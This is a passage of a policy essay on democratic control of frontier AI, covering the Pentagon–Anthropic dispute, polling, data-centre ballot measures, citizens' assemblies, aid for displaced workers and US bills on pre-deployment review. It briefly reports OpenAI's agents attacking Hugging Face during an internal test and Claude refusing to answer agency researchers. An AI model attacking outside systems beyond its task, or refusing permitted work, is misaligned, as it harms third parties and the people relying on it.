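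The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not Amodei. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the public. Anthropic's refusal did not take those decisions away from them, though, because the Pentagon could buy from another company and Amodei had offered to help it switch. "All lawful uses" also makes the law the only limit on what the military does with AI. That is democratic only if Congress keeps the law up to date, which it has so far failed to do.

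Two courts reached opposite results. In August, Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and broken the law on supply chain risks. She noted that officials kept negotiating with the company after calling it a danger. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel supply chain risk designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

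The rulings differ mostly because the designations were made under different laws. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in Lin's case requires a bad motive, while the appeals court held that the law in its case does not. The appeals judges relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, and thought it reasonable to fear a refusal during active operations. Lin had found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

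Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, and it was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely. Neither court was asked to decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, which is still up to Congress.

### Tools that can turn inward

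Amodei would let democracies use AI for defence in "all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He thinks autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy have legitimate uses but need great care. As an example of a gap in the law, he says a government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the US constitution. Nobody could have sorted through that many recordings before, but AI could use them to estimate how loyal each citizen is.

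This rule is incomplete because it doesn't settle who decides when a democracy has become too much like its adversaries. In June Amodei offered more specific proposals. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, including by the police, and stop the government from buying Americans' data in bulk from private companies. Judges or a legal panel might hold an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, or developers might train the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight.

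An off switch would also attract enemy hackers, and a weapon trained to recognise legitimate authority might misjudge it in battle. The Pentagon fears a model that refuses orders, while Amodei fears a drone army that never refuses them. Both fears are reasonable, and no design fully removes both. A ban on domestic use avoids much of this conflict because the weapon doesn't have to judge whether authority is legitimate.

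Amodei accepts democracies using some of these tools against autocracies abroad, but The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* warns that his company's products could also strengthen autocracy at home. Anthropic has supplied Claude to classified networks through Palantir, whose software American immigration officers use to track down migrants. The article accepts that this arrangement does not break Amodei's red lines.

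Democratic control has also come late to earlier technology. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk to find foreign terrorists. The public learned the details in 2013, when a contractor broke secrecy rules and leaked them. Courts, journalists and legislators did stop the programme, mostly because of that leak, but Congress didn't end it until 2015, about 14 years after it began.

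Competition with China is a weak reason to wait that long again. Banning the bulk purchase of Americans' data, or the use of autonomous weapons against Americans, would do little to weaken the forces that face a foreign army. Yet the Senate committee chose a text whose protections against domestic surveillance were less specific than those other Democrats had proposed.

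## Can a public be brought through the change in time?

Premise 2 is that democracies need time to win their citizens' consent. To win it, a government has to give people a say in decisions about AI and help those who lose work because of AI. It can do some of this within weeks or months, but the fastest methods either settle only narrow questions or waste a lot of money.

### What Americans want

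In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half thought competing with China was highly important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

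Poll answers depend heavily on the alternatives offered. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. But when the only choices were a ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban. The institute favours caution and used an opt-in online panel, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

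Mentioning China changes some minds, but not most. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, about 80% preferred a careful approach and 20% preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters Change Research polled in April 2026 wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

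Most Americans also want their country to lead in AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted to keep safety rules even if that meant slower AI development, and 79% thought it important for the United States to have the most advanced AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll of 2,051 adults, likewise found that most wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, and to develop it faster than China. Politicians who favor caution and those who favor speed can therefore each quote only the results that support them.

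Two older studies tested more directly how concern about China affects opinion. In 2024 America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked the same people about rapid AI development before and after they considered the threat of Chinese leadership. Support rose by 14 points, to 33%. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) reports a randomised experiment, which is a better test. A message urging the United States to stay ahead of China barely changed people's views. A warning that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war reduced agreement with more spending on military AI by 27%. But all these polls describe falling behind in the abstract, and a real Chinese attack might change opinion much more.

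The wish to slow down doesn't come from confidence in an American lead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 36% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June thought China was ahead in developing AI, while only 12% thought the United States was. Tests of the two countries' best models show the United States ahead. Only 43% of those surveyed called American leadership extremely or very important.

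People can also want rules without trusting the government to write them. The voters Fox polled split almost evenly over whether the technology industry, the states or Congress should oversee AI. In an earlier KPMG survey, 49% of Americans were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 86% of people in China, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). People in China may have been reluctant to criticise their government to a pollster, but that can't explain why confidence was also much higher in democratic India, at 70%.

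### Are democratic publics harder to persuade?

People in more democratic countries accept AI less readily. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) combined a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries, taken between November 2024 and January 2025, with the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy scores, which run from 0 to 10. Each extra point on the democracy scale was associated with 0.133 points less acceptance of AI. After adjusting for age, education, national income and knowledge of AI, the difference shrank to 0.046 points.

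On the adjusted figure, a country five points more democratic would score only about 0.23 lower on a seven-point scale. The pattern held when Kiss and Rosa-García left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and when they used democracy scores from 2017. But their fullest model estimates 11 effects from only 47 countries, and it can't show that democracy causes the scepticism. A democracy probably has a harder time persuading its public, but training people to use AI might make up much of the difference.

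Scepticism about AI need not divide a country politically. In a seven-country survey reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people who saw AI as risky, or knew more about it, supported regulation more strongly. Neither political ideology nor trust in government made a clear difference.

### What the midterms showed

McGuire expected AI to dominate the 2028 presidential election, but it already mattered in the midterms of 3 November 2026. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. The question combined AI and data centres, so a voter worried about electricity bills and one worried about superintelligence would have given the same answer. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Lau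 and colleagues report.

Voters also decided dozens of local measures on data centres. The most complete count is National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*, which lists 41 measures in ten states, 40 of which ended in favour of limits. Other totals differ because people counted at different times or included different things:

- Engadget counted 45 measures the morning after the election, when five places had not yet reported any votes.
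- Chen, in *Election results 2026*, cites a Ballotpedia count of at least 50, which covers ballots throughout 2026. Of the 47 decided by 4 November, 46 favoured limits.
- Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* gives 43 of 44, and includes measures against other infrastructure above a certain size.

All three agree with National Law Review that the industry won only once, in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Voters there rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects.

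Many of the successful measures only cap a data centre's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts, or pause construction for 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) overstates them by describing them as bans or halts on all planned facilities. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, count 265,967 votes on the measures, 77% of them for restrictions. The total is only about 0.2% of the turnout in the 2022 midterms. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so they probably came from places where opposition was already strong.

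### Power bills or AI?

Most people who oppose data centres give local reasons. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, described in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 65% opposed building data centres in their communities. When asked to explain why in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry.

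Anger about electricity bills has causes besides data centres. AP's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) reported that bills were already a leading issue in the 2025 elections in New Jersey, Virginia and Georgia. Analysts blamed data centres, but also the cost of modernising the grid and protecting it from extreme weather. In Ohio, which had about half of the local measures, worries about bills were equally common in cities, suburbs and farming areas, according to a researcher cited in Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*.

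Amodei sees hostility to data centres as largely an outlet for wider economic fears about AI, and there is some evidence for this. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 57% preferred a local ban on data centres to allowing them with no rules for AI. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was data centres whose AI had to meet safety rules, along with job protections such as retraining. A data centre would presumably make as much noise and use as much water in both cases, so some of the opposition seems to concern AI itself or its effect on jobs. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who expected it to help were more open to them.

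The local votes are therefore good evidence that people want a say over what companies build near them. They show little about which rules people want for frontier models, and if a town blocks a data centre, the company may just build it in another town.

### Can deliberation be quick?

Direct votes can be very quick. On 3 August, residents of Upper Sandusky, Ohio, submitted 301 signatures for a measure capping data centres at 25 megawatts. Officials accepted 192, 20 too few, but campaigners raised the total to 229 within two days. On 3 November, more than 76% of voters approved the cap. The process took three months from petition to decision, compared with 39 months for the EU's AI Act. But a yes-or-no vote suits a question like this much better than one about how to test a frontier model.

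A citizens' assembly is meant for harder questions. It usually works like this:

1. A government or parliament sets a question and, ideally, promises to answer the recommendations by a certain date.
2. Organisers invite thousands of randomly chosen people. From those who volunteer, they draw a group that matches the population in age, sex, region, education and sometimes opinion.
3. Experts and interest groups brief the members, who can question them.
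4. Members discuss the evidence in small groups, with trained facilitators who stop a few people from dominating.
5. Members draft recommendations and vote on them.
6. The government or parliament decides what to do.

Climate Assembly UK cost about £520,000, or roughly £4,800 for each of its 108 members, who met over six weekends in early 2020. Organisers sent 30,000 letters to recruit them. Random invitations don't remove every bias, because most people who receive one never reply.

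Assemblies on AI have taken a similar amount of time, with mixed results. Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected people for three weekends between February and April 2024 to write a vision for AI in Europe. The EU's Council and Parliament had already agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could influence later policy but came too late to shape the law. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research charity, ran a Citizens' Biometrics Council in 2020. Its 50 members spent about 60 hours on technologies such as facial recognition and called for stronger laws and an independent regulator. The government had not committed to acting on their advice, and did not open a consultation on a new legal framework for facial recognition until December 2025.

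Taiwan moved much faster. In March 2024 its digital ministry texted about 200,000 people and brought roughly 450 of them together in an online assembly to discuss false information, including fraudulent advertisements that used AI to imitate celebrities. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that made large platforms verify their advertisers. The government already wanted to act against fraud, so the assembly may have made the law easier to pass without being its main cause. Still, Taiwan's example shows that a democracy can consult a random group of citizens and pass a law within four months, at least on a narrow problem that angers nearly everyone.

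### Ovadya's proposals

Aviv Ovadya, a researcher on technology and democracy, wants governments and companies to use such methods routinely. In a 2023 essay for Imagining the Digital Future, he proposes four changes:

- **Representative deliberations** would give randomly selected citizens a regular part in decisions.
- **AI augmentation** would use AI to help people deliberate, for example by translating or summarising what they say.
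- **Democracy-as-a-service** would let specialist organisations run these processes for institutions that lack the skill.
- **Platform democracy** would give the public a say in decisions that technology companies now make alone.

Ovadya thinks these methods could work across borders, which matters because most people affected by American AI companies can't vote in the United States. He puts the chance of a dystopian 2040 above 95% without a huge effort. He thinks societies could reduce it to 10% if they spent a tenth as much on democratic innovation as on AI and also worked on safety and international agreements. He gives no calculation for either figure. Money may not be the main obstacle. A tenth of the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 would pay for tens of thousands of assemblies at the British price, but Parliament could still ignore them.

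Companies have tried a limited form of platform democracy. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. Participants could shape the rules, but Anthropic decided whether to use them.

### When AI predicts what people would approve

AI can shorten deliberation by doing some of the drafting. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), a study with more than 5,700 participants in Britain. Each person in a small group wrote down an opinion. A language model drafted statements for the whole group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred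 the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The mediators were other participants, not professionals, so the result doesn't show that AI is better than a skilled facilitator.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that democratic feedback works over years or decades, while technology changes much faster. Their more ambitious proposal is for AI systems to use detailed models of what people value and why, so that institutions can quickly apply those values to new situations. One of their examples is a set of "democratic agents" that negotiate over infrastructure in real time. They acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples.

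A system that predicts what citizens would approve has not obtained their consent. Consent matters partly because people can refuse, bargain or change their minds. Discussion often changes people's views, so a model of what they think today may not predict what they would conclude after hearing the evidence. Officials could also choose a model or a question that gives the answer they want, and citizens would have no vote to punish them with.

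Even a model that predicts most individuals' views correctly could get a close decision wrong. Suppose 48% of citizens support a proposal and 52% oppose it. A model that misclassifies 10% of opponents as supporters and 2% of supporters as opponents would predict 52.2% support. It would predict the wrong majority despite classifying nearly 94% of individuals correctly.

None of this rules out using AI to translate, summarise or suggest compromises, since Tessler's participants could read each statement and reject it. The public should likewise be able to reject an assembly's proposals, because 100 randomly selected people can't consent for everyone else. Ireland handled this well after an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended legalising abortion in 2017. Parliament studied the recommendations, and the public voted on the constitutional change the following year.

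### What could help people who lose their jobs

Even people who win an argument in an assembly will need other help if they can't pay the rent. Amodei proposes better data on job losses, wage insurance, incentives for employers to keep staff, training, and, if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, long-term income support or capital accounts. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a National Workforce Transition Fund that would pay for several of these, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), 66% of 3,152 adults supported programmes to teach workers AI skills on the job. The United States has tried versions of most of these policies, so there is evidence about how well they work.

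**Better measurement** costs little, but governments can't rely on companies to volunteer the information. In March 2025 New York began asking employers who announced large layoffs whether automation was a reason. None said yes in the first few months. That may have been true, or employers may have wanted to avoid bad publicity. Payroll and tax records would be harder to manipulate, but they show who lost a job, not why.

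**Training** has the longest record, through Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which paid for training and longer unemployment benefits for Americans who lost jobs to foreign competition. An official 2012 evaluation by Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates compared participants with similar unemployed workers over four years. It estimated a net cost to society of about $54,000 per participant, largely because people earned less while they trained.

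The economist Benjamin Hyman reached a more favourable result in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018). Some government investigators approved applications more readily than others, so whether similar workers got help depended partly on luck, and Hyman used this to estimate the effect. Workers who got help earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, although the annual benefit had faded by the end. Hyman's method deals better with hidden differences between workers, and he followed them for longer. His findings suggest that retraining can raise earnings, but a worker may have to wait years for the benefit and then retrain again.

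Well-designed courses do better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), by Lawrence Katz and colleagues, reviewed randomised trials of programmes that screened applicants and trained them for specific industries with good jobs. Earnings rose by roughly 12% to 34%. These programmes mostly served low-paid workers, and AI could eliminate some of the jobs they train people for.

**Wage insurance** pays people part of the difference when they take a lower-paid job. TAA's version covered half the loss for two years, up to $10,000, for workers aged 50 or over who earned less than $50,000 in the new job. Hyman and colleagues compared workers just above and below the age limit. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run, and the researchers calculated that the programme paid for itself. A 1990s randomised trial in Canada, which offered displaced workers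 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years, had a smaller effect, raising the share in full-time work after six months by only about four percentage points. Wage insurance may help an accountant move into another office job, but not if AI automates that job too.

**Retention incentives** pay employers to keep staff. During the pandemic, the US government lent small businesses about $800 billion through the Paycheck Protection Program and forgave most of the loans. David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2022 that only 23% to 34% of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs, and that each year of employment saved cost $169,000 to $258,000. They blamed the lack of a system for directing money to firms in trouble. A retention subsidy for AI would also have to distinguish jobs that need temporary protection from jobs that will never return. Chinese courts have taken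 a cheaper approach by making some dismissals due to automation more expensive for employers.

**Income support** would matter most if there were too few jobs to move into. In a trial by the research group OpenResearch, 1,000 low-income Americans received $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that recipients were two percentage points less likely to work and worked about 1.3 hours less a week. That is a small loss in a normal economy, and it might do no harm if employers no longer needed those hours. But giving every American adult $1,000 a month would cost over $3 trillion a year before any savings on other programmes.

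**Capital accounts** would give citizens a share of the profits that AI brings to investors. The U.S. government already offers $1,000 in an investment account to children born from 2025 to 2028. At 5% annual growth above inflation, that $1,000 would be worth about $2,400 after 18 years. To pay someone $1,000 a month from a 4% return, an account would need $300,000, or about $80 trillion for all American adults. A government could build these accounts over decades, but they would come too late for people who lose their jobs in the next few years.

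The table shows how long American programmes of each kind took to start.

| Policy | How fast it could start | What causes further delay |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | New York added its question in about two months | Employers may not report AI as the reason |
| Training | Existing courses can take new students within months | TAA courses could last up to two years |
| Wage insurance | One year from the 2002 law to the first TAA scheme | Workers must first find a new job |
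| Retention incentives | 7 days from the 2020 law to the first loan applications | Directing money to the right firms takes longer |
| Income support | 15 days from the 2020 law to the first stimulus deposits | Permanent payments need permanent funding |
| Capital accounts | One year from the 2025 law to the first contributions | Children can't normally withdraw money before 18 |

For each law in the table, the time is measured from the day the president signed it. Congress passed the 2020 measures within weeks because the emergency was obvious, and gradual job losses may not have the same effect. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that Congress pass a law in advance to start payments automatically when average unemployment rises by half a percentage point. A trigger for AI would need more detailed data than the national rate. If an occupation employing 2% of the workforce lost a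 fifth of its jobs and nobody found other work, national unemployment would rise by only 0.4 points, which is below that threshold. Congress would also have to reopen or replace TAA, which it let close to newly displaced workers in July 2022.

### Would people without jobs keep their political power?

Most of these policies assume that voters can make a government share the gains from AI. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) argues that automation might weaken their ability to do so. He concludes that ruling elites gave the vote to people with less power mainly because they needed them. Governments wanted soldiers and taxes for their wars, and industrialists wanted educated workers. Greater equality, and wealth that could be moved abroad, also made elites less afraid that poorer voters would tax them.

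AI could remove these reasons. Von Knebel describes an economic route to autocracy, in which automation concentrates wealth among a few owners, who then have more to lose from redistribution and need workers less. They block higher taxes, inequality grows, and they stand to lose even more under democracy. On a military route, governments replace soldiers with machines and use surveillance to prevent revolts. AI might also help autocrats process information centrally, which Soviet planners could not do well. Democratic decline may be hard to reverse. He cites research in which only about a fifth of democracies that had started to become more autocratic avoided breakdown.

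History supports only part of this argument. The Soviet Union needed millions of soldiers and workers but never gave them free elections. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, though it didn't need them as soldiers. Britain stopped conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from people it no longer drafted. Once people have the vote, it gives them power that doesn't depend on their work or military service. Politicians court retired people, who do little paid work and don't fight, because so many of them vote.

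Oil-rich states are von Knebel's best comparison, because their governments can fund themselves from a resource that few people work to produce. In 2001, Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy, but in 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no general harm to democracy. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered large oil fields in 1969, and it put much of the oil revenue into a public fund. An established democracy may therefore cope with automation better than a country that is not yet democratic.

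None of these cases is a full test, because these countries all still needed most adults to work. Workers can stop an economy by striking only while employers need them. The US government also depends on people having jobs, since it gets about half its revenue from individual income taxes and another third from payroll taxes. Kiss and Rosa-García cite a study of 72 countries that linked AI development to lower levels of democracy between 2010 and 2023, but AI had replaced few workers by then. Von Knebel himself warns that modern democracy is too recent, and has too few comparable cases, for confident generalisations.

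Voters could still defeat a heavily funded party in 2026. According to Capital B, Elon Musk spent $474 million supporting Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates, the most any individual had ever given in one election cycle, and the Republicans lost both chambers of Congress. If von Knebel is even partly right, voters have more bargaining power now than they will have after widespread automation. That is a reason to pass laws on income support and public ownership early, even if the payments start only when people need them.

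## What rules would put a public decision before deployment?

A company decides first to train a new AI model, then to use it internally, for example to write code for the next model, and finally to release it. Most proposals for a public decision focus on the release, but a law that covers only that step leaves the company free to train the model and use it internally as it likes.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and OpenAI had not released the model involved, so a rule about releases would not have applied. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. The bill has a similar gap, because it covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, according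 to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Training is harder to control because it poses the Collingridge dilemma: a technology's effects are hard to predict early and hard to control later. Before a training run, nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do, so officials would have to rely on forecasts. After the run, they can test the model, but spies can also steal it, and a company that has spent heavily on it will fight a refusal to let it deploy the model.

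### One model's path to approval

No American law requires pre-deployment approval for AI, as China in practice does for public chatbots, but bills in Congress contain most of the parts. An imaginary model might go through these steps:

1. A company plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, covers models trained with more than 10^26, so the company knows in advance that the rules will apply.
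2. The company notifies the regulator and submits a risk assessment. If the law covers training, it does this before the run starts.
3. Outside testers examine the model. Under the American AI Security Act, a bill from November, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to look for dangerous skills in hacking and in making weapons, and could take 30 more.
4. The regulator approves the model, refuses it, or approves it on conditions, such as a better safeguard against misuse.
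5. The company can appeal against a refusal. For emergency orders, the FRONTIER Act provides a fast hearing at which the Secretary of Commerce must justify the order, and then review by federal courts in Washington.
6. After release, the company reports serious incidents, and the regulator watches for abilities that the testers missed.
7. If the model turns out to be too dangerous, the regulator orders the company to restrict or withdraw it. This works for a model on the company's own servers. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so for those the decision in step 4 is final.

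The deadline in step 3 protects companies from a slow regulator. But if the regulator misses it, the American AI Security Act would let the company release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. An agency without enough staff would therefore approve models by default.

American drug law used to have the same default. Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly telling the manufacturer that its application was incomplete. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries, and Congress changed the law to require the FDA to approve every new drug before it could be sold. Kelsey's persistence had made up for a bad rule, but an AI regulator can't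 count on having a reviewer as persistent as she was.

Testers also need reliable tests. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, found that the key requirements in OpenAI's June blueprint for federal rules depend on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. A regulator can still refuse a model that fails today's tests, but a pass is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

### Four bills in Congress

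*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A fourth proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to The Standard.

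| Bill | Scope | Trigger | Power to block | State laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, with more duties for the largest | Training with more than 10^26 operations | Commerce Secretary can suspend development, internal use or release if catastrophe is imminent | July text blocks new state duties on the same subjects; November revision would keep stricter ones | July text in House committees |
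| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Planned release | No release without approval | Keeps stricter ones | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models, including those used only internally | Planned internal use or release | Commerce Secretary can block models that seem unacceptably dangerous | Keeps stricter ones | Discussion draft |
| Sanders–Casar | Advanced AI and superintelligence | Training with at least 10^25 operations | Pause until a new department is ready; permanent ban on superintelligence | No override reported | In House and Senate committees |

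The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, though they can reuse the text.

**The FRONTIER Act** places more duties on developers with higher revenue and AI spending. Any developer of a frontier model must publish a report on it by the time of release. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety plan and hire an auditor every year. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also retain an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed private body that judges whether the company's safeguards are good enough.

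This partly answers the objection that regulation helps incumbents by burdening small rivals with paperwork, because incumbents have to do the most. It also means a small company with a dangerous model faces the least scrutiny.

In most cases the company still decides whether to release its model. If a verification organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who can then step in, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). ARI, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, objects that this lets developers decide whether to release seriously dangerous models. The standard for safeguards is also loose, because the test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure diseases could use that test to justify a great deal of risk.

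The 10^26-operation threshold will become outdated. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires officials to review it at least every two years but only allows them to raise it. They could therefore exempt ordinary models that start to exceed the threshold, but they couldn't extend the law to dangerous models that better methods let companies build with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years a company could match a 10^26-operation model with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations and escape the law completely.

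**The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, is closest to the FDA's system for drugs, because a company would need approval for each release. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations for testing. Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement on 3 December.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Its sponsors, Republican Celeste Maloy and two Democrats, released an outline in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). CAISI, the government's AI testing body, could require companies to keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. It could also require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues note would in effect let it ban fully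 automated AI research.

Their main criticism is that most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 23-fold over those 18 months. Some of the wait is hard to avoid, because the government would have to recruit evaluators who could earn far more at the companies they inspect.

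**The Sanders–Casar bill** would deal with the staffing problem by barring companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system, or releasing a new one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. The length of the pause would depend on how quickly Congress funded the department and the president filled it. Unless the bill has an exception, the ban on modifying models could also stop a company from fixing a safety flaw.

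The bill's threshold of 10^25 operations is low. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twice that. The secretary of the new department would adjust the figure every year. The permanent ban would cover AI that surpasses people in most fields or could disempower humanity. Officials would have to recognise such a system before anyone built it, so they would again rely on forecasts. People who recklessly break some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years.

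### What the bills leave out

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. California and New York also count only single incidents, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Putting a million people out of work would not meet this definition. The public would get a decision about whether a model might help someone build a weapon, but not about the changes to work that make consent so hard to win.

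Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require AI companies to hold a public charter, renew it every ten years, and give board seats to a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Congress would have to approve the charters of companies worth $1 billion or more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). This gives elected politicians the most direct say of any of these plans. It also creates a risk of favouritism, because members of Congress would vote on companies that fund their campaigns or employ their constituents. Jayapal has published a framework, not a bill, and it does not yet define an AI company.

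### Should federal law override the states?

The FRONTIER Act's July text would stop states from adding duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports for frontier models. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. ARI objected that the override would start immediately and never expire, while the private market for verification would take years to develop. During that time, companies could face fewer rules than before.

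Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two original sponsors, has since changed her mind about the override. Her revision of 19 November would keep stricter state laws and make the federal rules a minimum. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new version, so the change may have lost her some bipartisan support.

In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his blog, thezvi, Amodei also says federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". He adds that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness.

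### What already applies

The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach 10^25 operations, the same figure as in the Sanders–Casar bill. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can examine the model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

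But European developers don't need permission before they release a model. The Act mostly covers models that companies put on the EU market, so it may not apply to a model that an American company uses only in its own laboratory. The Commission would also have to be willing to withdraw an American product while the Trump administration is pressing for lighter rules.

American states rely on disclosure and audits. Tam, in *United States*, summarises the main laws:

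- California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.
- Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

California's law also partly covers internal use, because large developers must send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from that use. But published plans are only useful if companies follow them. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy the law and kept a separate policy for its real decisions.

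The federal government relies only on voluntary commitments. In September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks companies to have internal and external auditors assess safety. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's new SI Force has told frontier developers to hire their outside auditors by 31 December. A company that misses the deadline won't be breaking a law, though it may displease the president.

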